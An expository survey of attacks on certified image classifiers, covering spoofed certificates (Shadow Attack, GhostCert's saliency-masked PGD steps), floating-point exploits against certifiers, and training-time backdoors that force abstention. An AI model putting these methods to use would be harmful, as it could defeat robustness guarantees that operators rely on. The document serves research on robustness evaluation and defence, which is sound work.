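# How much access should an attacker be given when certified classifiers are tested? Gradients, certificates and control of sampling

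## What a certified classifier guarantees

A certified classifier is a machine-learning model that returns a label for each input, along with a distance called the certified radius and a guarantee that no change to the input smaller than that radius can alter the label. Most research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list. An attacker can usually make these networks change a correct label by altering the picture's pixels very slightly, often too slightly for a person to see. The altered picture is called an adversarial example.

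The attacker's task is an optimisation problem. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, write it as a search for the input x′ that lies nearest to the original x among all inputs with a different label. What counts as nearest depends on the measure of distance. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between two pictures treated as long lists of pixel values; the ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. An exact solution is too expensive for large networks, so attackers follow gradients, the derivatives of the network's error with respect to each pixel. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), fixes a distance in advance and looks for the most damaging change within it. One step, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use, is

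xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + η · sign ∇L(xᵗ, y) )

where xᵗ is the picture after t steps, y is its correct label, L is the loss (a number that grows as the network's scores move away from y), ∇L is the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels, and η is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of change for each pixel. Π is the projection: whenever a step overshoots the permitted distance, it moves the picture back to the nearest permitted one.

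A PGD attack that finds no adversarial image does not prove that none exists. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a small network classifying a handwritten eight. PGD ran for 200 steps from each of 10 random starting points, and could change each pixel by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The worst image it found was still labelled an eight. An exhaustive search within the same limit found an image that the network labelled a two.

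Let r* be the distance from x to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. A certificate is a number r that some method can prove is no greater than r*. This number is often smaller than r*, but no attack can change the label by moving x a distance less than r.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing produces such certificates for almost any network, because it makes no assumptions about the network's architecture. Earlier researchers had proposed the method with looser guarantees; Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the version now in general use. It starts from an ordinary classifier f, the base classifier, and builds a second one from it, the smoothed classifier g, which returns the label that f gives most often to noisy copies of the input:

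g(x) = the label c for which P( f(x + noise) = c ) is largest, with noise ~ N(0, σ²I).

The notation N(0, σ²I) means that each pixel value receives independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The designer chooses this noise level once and uses it for every input.

Smoothing helps because a small shift of x moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same small amount. The old cloud and the new one mostly overlap, so the probability of each label can change only so much, however jagged f itself may be. Cohen and colleagues turned this into a theorem. Let pA be the probability of the most likely label under noise and pB the probability of the runner-up. Then g returns the same label for every input at an ℓ2 distance from x of less than

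R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the point that has a share p of the area under the standard bell curve to its left. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, and the value grows without limit as p approaches 1. The theorem still holds if pA is replaced by a lower bound on it and pB by an upper bound.

Most implementations use a simpler form. Probabilities sum to one, so pB can never exceed 1 − pA, and Φ⁻¹(1 − p) equals −Φ⁻¹(p). Substituting gives

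R = σΦ⁻¹(pA),

which is positive only when pA is above one half. The simplification costs something when the remaining probability spreads over many labels. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.6 and pB = 0.1, the two-sided formula gives a radius of 0.38 and the one-sided formula only 0.13. Cohen and colleagues found that in practice one runner-up tends to take nearly all of the remainder, and then the two forms almost agree.

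The proof for two labels is short. Suppose we know only that f gives label A to noisy copies of x with probability pA. Among all classifiers that fit this fact, a linear classifier with its boundary perpendicular to a perturbation δ has the largest drop in the probability of A when the input moves by δ. This follows from an argument close to the Neyman–Pearson lemma of statistics. The linear classifier's probability of A at the shifted input is Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. This is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA).

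If σ = 0.5 and the lower bound on pA is 0.90, the radius is R = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. At a distance of 0.32, label A still has a probability of at least 0.74. At 0.64 this lower bound falls to 0.5 and the guarantee ends. On the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, a perturbation of length 0.64 could change one pixel value by about 163, or a thousand of them by about 5 each.

No larger radius can be guaranteed from the information used to compute R. For any perturbation longer than R, Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier with the same probabilities at x for which the perturbation does change the label. Real networks are seldom this worst case, so the true distance to the nearest label change may be far greater than R. Cohen and colleagues also describe a smoothed classifier whose label is the same everywhere, but to which the theorem assigns an arbitrarily small radius. In *Double Bubble,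 Toil and Trouble*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues obtain larger radii for some inputs by also computing certificates at neighbouring points. If a neighbour's certified region completely encloses the one around x, the radius at x can grow. This enlarged the certificates of more than 80% of the pictures they tried from Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of a standard photograph collection, by about 5% on average. An attack on g can succeed only outside the certified radius, and experiments are needed to find how far outside.

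### Voting and certifying with a limited sample

Nobody can compute pA exactly when f is a neural network, so the theorem is about an ideal smoothed classifier with exact probabilities, as if it drew infinitely many noisy copies. In practice, a finite-sample classifier draws n copies and counts votes. Cohen and colleagues give two procedures for this, PREDICT and CERTIFY, each with an error rate α that the operator sets in advance.

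PREDICT returns a label without a radius. It runs n noisy copies of the input through f, takes the two labels with the most votes, and tests whether a fair coin could plausibly have produced the split between them. If the p-value is at most α, PREDICT returns the winner. Otherwise it abstains, returning no label. For example, if α is 0.001 and 100 votes are divided between two labels, PREDICT returns the winner at a split of 67 to 33 but abstains at 66 to 34. The probability that PREDICT returns a label other than the ideal classifier's is at most α.

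Abstention is fairly rare on ordinary pictures. In a test on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, PREDICT abstained on 12% of pictures with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Most of the abstentions at 100 copies were on pictures that the ideal classifier would have got wrong. But an attacker can make abstentions common. A perturbation slightly shorter than R may leave the top label with a probability barely above one half, and the vote is then too close for PREDICT to return a label, even though the certificate is correct.

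CERTIFY draws two separate samples to compute a label and a radius. The first is small, 100 copies in most of the experiments, and is used only to pick the label that looks most likely. The second is large, typically 100,000 copies, and CERTIFY counts how many of these f assigns to the chosen label. From the count it computes a lower bound on pA by the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to bound an unknown probability from a number of successes. With α = 0.001, about 90,300 votes out of 100,000 would give the bound of 0.90 in the example above. If the bound exceeds one half, CERTIFY returns the label and a radius equal to σΦ⁻¹ of the bound; otherwise it abstains. CERTIFY uses a fresh second sample because a label chosen partly by luck would tend to get too high an estimate from the same votes.

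With probability at least 1 − α over the random draws, if CERTIFY returns a radius, the ideal smoothed classifier is constant within it. At α = 0.001, the chance that the sample produces a false certificate is at most one in a thousand. Certification is slow because it needs many samples, since a smaller n gives a looser bound and so a smaller radius. Certifying one ImageNet picture took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a single graphics card, while PREDICT with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, put the time for 50,000 ImageNet pictures at more than 1,500 hours on such a card. They train a second network to estimate the noisy probabilities in one pass, correct for its errors, and feed the result into the same formula for R.

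Classifiers with these guarantees are also less accurate. With the best noise level for each radius, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers were correct and certified on 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. Large radii need heavy noise, which makes the pictures harder to recognise.

### Certificates without sampling

Other methods derive the certificate from the network's own arithmetic. Interval bound propagation starts with a box that contains every permitted version of the input, with each pixel value between x − ε and x + ε, and computes how each layer changes the box. A linear layer with weights W and offset b turns the box's centre μ into Wμ + b and its half-width r into |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. For example, if a unit computes 2a − b from two inputs, each uncertain by 0.1, its output is uncertain by 0.3. For an increasing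 activation function, the method applies the function to both ends of each interval. At the last layer, every label has a lowest and a highest possible score. If one label's lowest score exceeds the highest score of every other label, the predicted label can't change anywhere in the box. The boxes contain many combinations of values that no real input produces, so on an ordinary network the bounds are often too loose to prove anything. Gowal and colleagues addressed this by penalising the network for bad worst-case scores during training while slowly enlarging ε from zero, and the network adapted until the bounds became tight. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) states that the technique is at the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training.

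A Lipschitz certificate relies on a bound, K, such that a network's score never changes by more than K times the distance the input moves. An input keeps its label within a radius equal to its score's margin from the decision boundary divided by K, so a margin of 3 and a bound of 2 give a radius of 1.5. Multiplying the bounds of the individual layers gives a bound for the whole network, but the product can be far too loose. For example, ten layers with a bound of 2 each give 1,024. Designers therefore build networks from layers that preserve distances, which keeps K at 1. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled this design up to two billion parameters and certified 22.4% of ImageNet pictures at an ℓ2 radius of 1, well ahead of earlier Lipschitz networks but short of the 37% that smoothing had reached in 2019. They argue that the method is still worthwhile because even a 0.1% chance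 of a false certificate is too high for security-critical uses.

Neither method involves sampling. An attacker may want the network's gradients and certificates, but has no random draws to predict and no number of noisy copies to match. Those issues arise only with randomized smoothing.

The theorem behind smoothing and the deterministic proofs assume nothing about an attacker. The certificate holds for every change shorter than R, whatever an attacker knows. An experiment that attacks a certified model, however, has to specify an attacker, and the results depend on that specification. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* reports an early example. Against an ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25, the attack found adversarial examples for 17% of the certified pictures within 1.5 times the certified radius and for 53% within twice the radius. The attacker had the gradients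 of the base classifier, knew the noise level, and averaged over 1,000 noisy copies at each of 20 steps. Cohen and colleagues add that the quantity they maximised, the average loss under noise, isn't quite the one that decides the vote, and they leave effective attacks on smoothing to others. An attacker with no gradients, or with ten copies per step, would probably have found fewer adversarial examples against the same classifier. Anyone who reports such a percentage therefore needs to justify how much the attacker was allowed to see and influence.

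## Which attacks a certificate rules out and which it leaves open

A true certificate holds for every change shorter than R, so no form of access, including access to the network's weights, gradients and certificates, helps an attacker alter a certified label by a change that short. *Certified Federated Adversarial Training* (2021) points out that no attack algorithm can succeed inside the guarantee of a sound certifier, one that never certifies anything false, so attackers have to find another route.

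The argument holds only if the theorem's conditions are met. The operator has to run the same model that the certifier examined, add noise that is actually Gaussian and do the arithmetic accurately. A finite-sample classifier also adds a small chance of error. The noise must have the same distribution at x and at the perturbed input x + δ, but some recent methods let it vary with the input and even with the perturbation. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) explains that this can undermine the guarantee, because an attacker who changes the input then also changes the noise. The perturbed input therefore goes to a different smoothed classifier from the one in the certificate.

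That leaves an attacker with four goals. One is to change the label with a perturbation longer than R. Another is to obtain a spoofed certificate, which is a valid certificate for a wrong label on a manipulated input. An attacker can also exploit an implementation flaw that makes a certificate false, or force the model to abstain so often that it becomes useless. The theorem prevents none of these, so access can affect all of them.

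### Label changes outside the radius

Only a search can show how far beyond R the label first changes, if it changes at all, and an attacker with less access tends to find fewer of these changes.

A perturbation outside the certified radius can still be invisible. According to Cullen and colleagues, an ℓ2 radius of r covers ℓ∞ changes only up to r/√d, where d is the number of pixel values. A typical ImageNet input has about 150,000 pixel values, so √d is about 388. An ℓ2 radius of 0.64 therefore guarantees the label only against changes of up to 0.0016 per pixel value, which is less than half a step on the scale of 0 to 255. Changing every pixel value by one full step would be invisible to a person, but it has an ℓ2 length of 1.5, more than twice the radius. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates of this kind are unlikely to cover rotating or shifting the picture.

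### Spoofed certificates

An input that barely crosses a decision boundary lands where the vote is close, so its certified radius is tiny or zero. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) points out that a zero radius would probably trigger an inspection in a working system. The attacker therefore has a reason to want a certificate too, and the paper's Certification Aware Attack uses certified radii to guide its search.

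Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, showed how to obtain large radii for wrong labels. Their Shadow Attack moves a picture well past the boundary, into a region where nearly all noisy copies receive the same wrong label. This takes a long perturbation, so they dropped PGD's fixed limit on distance and penalised changes that a person would notice. For a wrong label ȳ, the attacker looks for the δ that maximises

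−L(x + δ, ȳ) − λc C(δ) − λtv TV(δ) − λs Dissim(δ).

L is the loss for the wrong label ȳ, and it falls as the network's prediction moves towards ȳ. C grows with the average change to each colour channel. TV, the total variation, grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels of δ, so it is small for smooth changes. Dissim grows when red, green and blue change by different amounts, so it penalises recolouring an area more than lightening or darkening it. The λ values set the weight of each penalty.

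To attack a smoothed classifier, the attacker averages the loss L over 400 noisy copies of the input and takes 300 gradient steps. This requires the base classifier's gradients and the noise level, but the attacker does not need to request a certificate during the search. The certified radius depends on how strongly the classifier's predictions on the noisy copies agree, so pushing them all towards the target class ȳ also enlarges the radius.

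Ghiasi and colleagues tested the attack on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. On pictures for which the classifier didn't abstain, a version that could alter the colour channels separately always found an adversarial example. A version that had to change every channel equally succeeded 98.5% of the time.

| Pictures | Noise level σ | Unmodified pictures | Shadow Attack pictures |
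|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the spoofed radii are larger on average than the natural ones. That is true on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet the spoofed radii are about equal at the lowest noise level and clearly smaller at the other two. They tried only ten of the 999 wrong labels on ImageNet to save computing time, so a fuller search might have found larger radii. Even so, a radius of 0.64 on a wrongly labelled image would hardly look suspicious.

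The attack also works on certificates that involve no sampling. CROWN-IBP is a training method that combines interval bounds with tighter linear ones. To attack its networks, Ghiasi and colleagues used the term in the training loss that rewards tight bounds. On CIFAR-10, with a permitted change of 8/255 per pixel value, nine small networks certified a wrong label on an average of 33% of the attacked pictures, but certified the correct label on only 28% of unmodified pictures. When the attack aimed only at a wrong label and ignored the bounds, its failure rate rose by roughly half. Knowing how the certifier works therefore helps an attacker beyond what the network's ordinary loss provides.

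#### GhostCert

The Shadow Attack's perturbations are long. Vo, Haq and colleagues (2025), in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, asked whether much shorter ones would be enough. They give the attacker the network's architecture, its parameters and the noise level. Their attack, GhostCert, changes only the parts of the picture that matter most to the classifier:

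1. Segment Anything, an image-segmentation model, divides the picture into regions that follow natural edges.
2. A saliency map, which the attacker computes from the network's gradients or attention, marks the pixels with the most influence on the label.
3. Each region receives a score: the saliency inside it, divided by the sum of its area and the picture's total saliency. The attacker combines the five regions with the highest scores into a mask.
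4. PGD then raises the average loss over a batch of noisy copies, changing only pixels inside the mask and keeping the ℓ2 length of the perturbation within a budget.

Vo and colleagues tested GhostCert with budgets of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 on a single smoothed network, a smoothed ensemble of three networks, and DensePure, which uses a diffusion model to remove the noise from each copy of a picture before a classifier labels it. For each model and noise level, they used 100 ImageNet pictures that the model had classified correctly and certified. For comparison, they ran the Shadow Attack both in its original form and with GhostCert's budgets.

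In untargeted attacks, where any wrong label counts as a success, GhostCert succeeded on nearly 100% of pictures against the ensemble at σ = 0.25, while the Shadow Attack levelled off at 40%. Against DensePure at the same noise level, success rates ranged from 30% to 100% for GhostCert and from 30% to 65% for the Shadow Attack, depending on the budget. These untargeted figures may overstate the spoofing, because the extended version of the paper counts every picture that the model no longer certifies under its original label, which would include abstentions.

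The targeted results are clearer evidence, because an attack succeeds only if the model certifies the specific wrong label the attacker chose. Against the ensemble at σ = 0.25, GhostCert succeeded on over 80% of pictures and the Shadow Attack on just over 20%. More noise made targeted attacks much harder. In a smaller test on 20 pictures at σ = 0.5, GhostCert succeeded on 30% with a budget of 10 and on none with a budget of 2. When Vo and colleagues replaced the five most salient regions with five random ones, the 30% success rate fell to zero.

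In untargeted attacks on the single network, the spoofed radii approached or exceeded those of the original pictures. In attacks on the ensemble, they did so at σ = 0.5 but fell short at σ = 1.0. One picture had a radius of 0.40 before the attack. GhostCert moved it a distance of 4 and obtained a radius of 1.23 for a wrong label, while the Shadow Attack moved it 13.28 and obtained 1.14. The experiments certified with 1,000 noisy copies and an error rate of 0.001. If σ was 0.5 in this example, 1.23 is the largest radius these settings allow, which means that all 1,000 copies were given the wrong label.

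The claim that people can't see the changes has weaker support. Vo and colleagues showed online workers pairs of attacked pictures and asked which looked more natural. Between 58% and 74% chose GhostCert's over the Shadow Attack's, depending on the budget. This comparison doesn't test whether a person would notice that a picture had been altered. Still, a change of length 4, spread evenly over an ImageNet picture, shifts each pixel value by fewer than 3 steps out of 255.

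### Whether a certificate shows that an input is clean

Both groups stress that a spoofed certificate is true. The model gives the same label to every input within the certified radius of the altered picture, but that label is wrong.

Cullen and colleagues argue that, in general, a certificate does not by itself show whether someone has attacked the input. A certificate gives a distance within which the model's label stays the same. It contains no information about the correct label, which nobody knows when a new picture arrives. The certified picture may be a clean one with the right label, a clean one with a wrong label, or one that an attacker has already moved across a boundary. Their example is a smoothed classifier that gives every picture the same label with probability 0.75. At σ = 0.5 it would certify any picture at a radius of 0.34, and its certificates would be worthless. The CIFAR-10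 radii above contradict the idea that attacked pictures tend to have smaller radii because they often lie near a boundary. Cullen and colleagues call that idea a heuristic with no theory behind it.

One reply is that a certificate was never meant to detect manipulated inputs. Cohen and colleagues' theorem states that the label is constant around an input and makes no claim about whether it is correct. But researchers sometimes read more into certificates. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) states that certifying each prediction as it is made can guarantee that no attacker manipulated the input. Taken literally, this is false, because the Shadow Attack had already produced manipulated inputs that were certified.

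A certificate is useful because it shows that an alteration shorter than the certified radius did not change the label, although it can't show that the picture is unaltered. Suppose a model certifies a picture x′ at radius R′, and an attacker made x′ by moving an original x less than R′. Distance is the same in both directions, so x lies inside the certified region around x′, and the model gives both pictures the same label. If it would have labelled x correctly, then it has labelled x′ correctly too. Cullen and colleagues accept that the label stays constant against an attacker with a limited reach.

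Ruling out short-distance attacks helps only to the extent that something keeps attackers to such distances. In the GhostCert example, the attacker moved the picture by 4, about three times the radius of the resulting certificate and ten times that of the original. Cullen and colleagues answer the objection that partial protection is still protection by predicting that the word "guarantee" will lead operators to neglect other defences. They offer no direct evidence for this prediction. Even if it is wrong, they are right that the theorem does not support treating a large radius as a sign that the label is correct.

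### Failures of the implementation

The proofs behind certificates use real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. Nearly every operation therefore rounds its result, and the computed radius can be slightly larger than the true one. In the thin shell between the two radii, the theorem doesn't guarantee the constant label that the software certifies.

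Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched this shell for adversarial examples. Their attacker fully knows the classifier and the certification procedure, and can ask for the certified radius of any input. The simplest target is a linear classifier, which returns the sign of w·x + b. Its exact radius is the distance to the boundary, |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. The attacker moves the input by the computed radius along w, straight at the boundary, then tries thousands of neighbouring points by changing coordinates to adjacent floating-point numbers. If one of these points changes the label and is no further from the original input than the computed radius, the certificate is false. In one case the certified radius was 333.6087764918925, and a perturbation of length 333.6087764918924 changed the label. Ordinary PGD would not find such a point, because the search has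 to be extremely fine and the rounding errors need not follow the gradient.

The software that measures the perturbation also rounds, so Jin and colleagues used two standards of success. Under the weak standard, ordinary software measures the perturbation's length and may round it down. The strong standard instead uses an upper bound on the true length. On random linear classifiers with many inputs, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time under the weak standard and 5% under the strong one. On linear classifiers of handwritten digits, the best rates were 23% and 0.16%. Much of the apparent success therefore came from how the perturbation was measured, but the certificates should have ruled out even the successes under the strong standard.

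Jin and colleagues tested neural networks only under the weak standard and found them vulnerable too. β-CROWN, a well-known certifier, wrongly approved 53 of 2,078 adversarial images on a very small network. A certifier based on mixed-integer programming, an exact optimisation method, approved 16% on an ordinary network with one hidden layer of 100 units.

The results on randomized smoothing are harder to interpret. The highest success rate was 21%, with σ = 7 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1 and only 100 noisy copies. With 10,000 copies it fell to 5%, and when σ was also reduced to 1, the attack succeeded on one picture out of 2,115. Rounding errors in the formula for the radius don't shrink as the sample grows, so most of these label changes probably came from small and noisy votes.

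Jin and colleagues show that subtracting a fixed safety margin from every radius is not safe, however large the margin, because the error depends on the data and on the number of operations. They built linear classifiers whose computed radius was wrong by as much as 1,000. They propose rounded interval arithmetic instead, which replaces each number with a pair of floating-point numbers that enclose it, rounding the lower one down and the upper one up. One third, for example, becomes an interval from 0.33…33 to 0.33…37. After the last step the true radius must lie in the final interval, and the software reports the lower end. On the random linear classifiers, this method reduced the attack's success rate to 0% under both standards. They did not test it on neural networks.

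Later work found a limit to this kind of repair. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, note that interval arithmetic encloses the result of the ideal network, while the operator runs a floating-point version that may give a different result. The order of operations alone can change the result. In double precision with rounding down, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ equals 0, because the format can't represent 2⁵³ + 1, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 equals 1. Graphics cards often add numbers in an unpredictable order. Szász and colleagues built networks with a hidden component that detects the order or precision of the arithmetic and changes the network's behaviour accordingly. Every certifier they tested failed to bound the output of these networks correctly.

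Unlike Jin and colleagues' attacker, this one designs the network and knows which machine it will run on. An attacker who can only alter inputs to an honestly built network can exploit only the thin shell of rounding errors. The implementation of a smoothed classifier can also fail separately if its source of random noise is faulty.

### Forced abstention

An attacker can force abstentions within the certified region, because the vote can become too close for PREDICT there. Take the earlier example with σ = 0.5, a top-label probability of at least 0.90 and a radius of 0.64, and suppose PREDICT uses 100 noisy copies and an error rate of 0.001, so the top label needs 67 votes. If its probability stays at 0.80 or above, it gets fewer than 67 votes less than one time in a thousand. The formula for the shifted probability guarantees 0.80 only up to a distance of 0.5 × (1.28 − 0.84) = 0.22, so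 the classifier reliably returns an answer over only about the first third of the radius. In the rest of the certified region it may abstain, but it returns a wrong answer with probability at most α.

Vo and colleagues recorded many abstentions from failed spoofing attacks. In targeted attacks on the single network at σ = 0.5, GhostCert made the model abstain on 84% of pictures with a budget of 2. With a budget of 8, the abstention rate fell to 38% because more attacks obtained a certificate for the target label. Causing these abstentions required only the access already assumed for spoofing.

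Lorenz and colleagues studied an attacker who uses access to training to plant a backdoor, a hidden response to some trigger. In their experiments, the trigger was a white 4 × 4 pixel square in the corner of the picture. Backdoors usually produce a particular wrong label, but this one makes the certifier fail. The network behaves normally on clean pictures and passes its evaluation, and the attacker later adds the trigger to any input they want to keep from being certified. Lorenz and colleagues used certifiers that propagate bounds through the network, without random sampling.

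The study compared two levels of access. With direct access, the attacker controls the training itself, for example as a supplier of finished models, and adds a term to the loss that makes the bounds of different labels overlap whenever the trigger is present. With indirect access, the attacker can only add pictures to the training data. These carry the trigger and random labels, so the network never learns a confident answer for such pictures and the certifier finds no clear margin.

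On handwritten digits, with a permitted change of 0.02 per pixel value, the direct attack left 97.1% of clean pictures certified but only 14.6% of those with the trigger. In a variant, Lorenz and colleagues also trained the network to label triggered pictures correctly. At a permitted change of 0.05, this network certified 94.1% of clean pictures. It labelled 98.6% of triggered pictures correctly but certified none of them, a drop of 95 percentage points from a network without the backdoor. Their abstract attributes a drop of this size to adding 1% of poisoned data, but in their tables only the attacker with full control of training achieved it. Poisoning 1% of the data achieved drops of up to about 85 points, which is still severe damage from an attacker with so little access.

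Poisoning failed in one setting, where the victim used certified training with a permitted change of 0.05 and the network still certified 93.6% of triggered pictures. But networks trained in this way labelled only 8.8% of triggered pictures correctly on average, about what guessing among ten digits would achieve, so most of those certificates were for wrong labels. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that this kind of training rewards wide margins so heavily that, without meaningful labels to learn from, the network gives arbitrary but highly robust answers.

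The damage from abstention depends on what the operator does when the model gives no answer. Lorenz and colleagues write the average cost of a prediction as

c_total = c_model + a · c_fallback,

where a is the share of inputs on which the model abstains. They estimate that a person takes about 1,000 times as long as a network to classify a picture. If the cost is in proportion, the direct attack at 0.02 would raise the average cost from about 30 times that of a single network prediction to about 855 times, provided that every picture carried the trigger. One of their examples is an app store that sends every uncertified program to human reviewers, whom an attacker could swamp by putting the trigger into a popular software library. Another is a self-driving car that hands control to the driver whenever it can't certify a traffic sign.

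Existing defences did little against this backdoor. Two detection methods, Neural Cleanse and trojan network detection, found nothing because both look for a trigger that pushes inputs towards one particular label, and this backdoor has no target label. Removing the 75% of neurons in one layer that were least active on clean pictures, and then retraining, raised the certified share of triggered pictures from 15.6% to 38.0%, compared with 90.8% for clean ones. Lorenz and colleagues advise operators to build a fallback that can handle the system's full load, because an attacker may be able to trigger the fallback at will.

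## What "white-box" means for a certified model

Researchers usually classify attackers as white-box, grey-box or black-box, according to how much they know. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the machine-learning system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters (the settings that designers choose by hand). A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system, but may be able to submit inputs and see the predictions. A grey-box attacker falls in between, and might know the architecture but not the weights, or have the weights but not the training data.

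*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) uses a narrower definition, in which a white-box attacker has complete knowledge of the model and its parameters. An attacker who has downloaded the weights but never seen the training pictures is white-box by this definition and grey-box by NIST's. The difference hardly matters for attacks on a finished classifier, because the attacker can compute gradients from the weights alone. Carlini and colleagues add that black-box access varies a lot. The attacker may have a limited number of queries, and each query may return the probability of every label or only the predicted label (label-only access).

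Published work uses "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box" loosely. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reviews 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that four leading security conferences accepted between 2019 and 2021. In one paper the white-box attacker has no training data, but another paper calls an attacker with the same knowledge grey-box. One black-box attacker has no substitute data, while another has trained models for the same task. Apruzzese and colleagues also point out that researchers often use "box" to mean only the network, although an attacker faces a whole system in which the network is one component.

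With randomized smoothing, what a white-box attacker knows depends on which classifier is treated as the box. If it is the base classifier, full knowledge covers the weights and architecture, and access to the noise level σ must be specified separately. If it is the smoothed classifier, full knowledge includes σ, which is part of that classifier's definition. The finite-sample classifier that actually runs also includes the sample count n, the error rate α, the certification code and a source of random noise. Calling an attacker "white-box" therefore leaves unclear whether the attacker may predict the random draws. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend dropping the term and stating, for each component, whether the attacker's knowledge is perfect, limited or zero, and whether the attacker can read the component or also write to it.

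### Kerckhoffs's principle

Auguste Kerckhoffs stated in 1883 that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows everything about it except a key. Cryptographers follow this rule, and Carlini and colleagues apply it to machine learning. Testers should assume that the attacker knows how a defence works, because nobody can count on keeping an algorithm secret. The rule doesn't oblige an operator to publish anything, and hiding the weights may well slow an attacker down, but a claim of security shouldn't depend on keeping them hidden.

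Carlini and colleagues give two tests for a legitimate secret. The defender must be able to replace it easily if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to work it out by querying the system. Random numbers that the defender draws anew for each prediction pass both tests, and they respect the principle as long as the attacker knows their distribution. A single random vector that the defender adds to every output fails the second test, because an attacker who knows what the output should have been can recover the vector by subtracting the correct output from the one they see.

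### Knowing, influencing and working on a copy

Kerckhoffs's principle is about knowledge, and knowing how a system works doesn't give anyone the power to change it. Vassilev and colleagues accordingly list an attacker's knowledge separately from their capabilities, which include control of the training data, the model's parameters, the test inputs and the source code. Every attacker on a deployed classifier controls some test inputs, because the attack consists of altering an input, but any further control needs its own justification.

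The attacks in the previous section show why the distinction is needed. GhostCert's attacker reads the parameters and the noise level but changes only the picture. In the backdoor study by Lorenz and colleagues, the attacker with direct access chooses the parameters. Both attackers could claim "access to the model". Vassilev and colleagues mention the random number generator as source code that an attacker might modify. Suppose someone replaced a smoothed classifier's generator with one that always returned zero. All the noisy copies would be identical and would receive the same label, so CERTIFY would return its largest possible radius for every input. An attacker who only knew which generator the operator uses could not do this.

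A second distinction is between the deployed model and an attacker's own copy. Someone who has the weights can run or change their copy in any way, for example by replacing the last layer, drawing 10,000 noisy versions of an input where the deployed model draws 100, using a different σ, or retraining part of the network. These changes don't affect the deployed model's answers, and they require only the weights and enough computing time.

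An attack goes beyond white-box access if it changes how the deployed model behaves on an untouched input. A white-box attacker can replace the last layer of a private copy, but replacing it on the operator's server exceeds that access. Researchers who run both sides of an experiment on one computer can easily confuse the two. They should run the final altered picture through the original classifier, because a success on the modified copy may not carry over.

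### Parameters and keys in a smoothed classifier

Both distinctions apply to every part of a finite-sample classifier:

| Ingredient | What an attacker gains by knowing it | What an attacker gains by changing it in the deployed system |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Gradients and a working private copy | A backdoor, or a different classifier altogether |
| Noise level σ | The right amount of noise for that copy | False radii, if the formula still uses the old σ |
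| Sample count n | An estimate of how much the vote will vary | More abstentions and smaller radii, if n falls |
| Error rate α | The number of votes a label needs | Certificates based on weak evidence, if α rises |
| Certification code | Rounding errors to exploit | Any certificate the attacker likes |
| Random draws | A chance to fit the input to those particular noisy copies | Noisy copies that favour the wrong label |

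An attacker who can change σ can do much more damage than one who only knows it. If an attacker halved the noise that the system adds, from 0.5 to 0.25, but left 0.5 in the formula for R, every radius would be twice as large as the theorem supports. Knowing σ alone doesn't let an attacker make a certificate false.

The weights make a poor secret key. Replacing them means retraining the network, and Carlini and colleagues note that adversarial examples often work on separately trained models, so the old attack might still work on the new weights. An attacker can also learn about the weights by querying the model and training a substitute on its answers.

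The noise level σ doesn't work as a secret either. Designers usually train the base classifier on pictures with the same noise, so changing σ tends to mean retraining. An attacker can also easily recover σ from a system that returns certificates along with its estimates of pA. For example, a radius of 0.64 with a bound of 0.90 on pA gives σ = 0.64/1.28 = 0.5. And σ describes the distribution of the noise, which is public under Kerckhoffs's principle.

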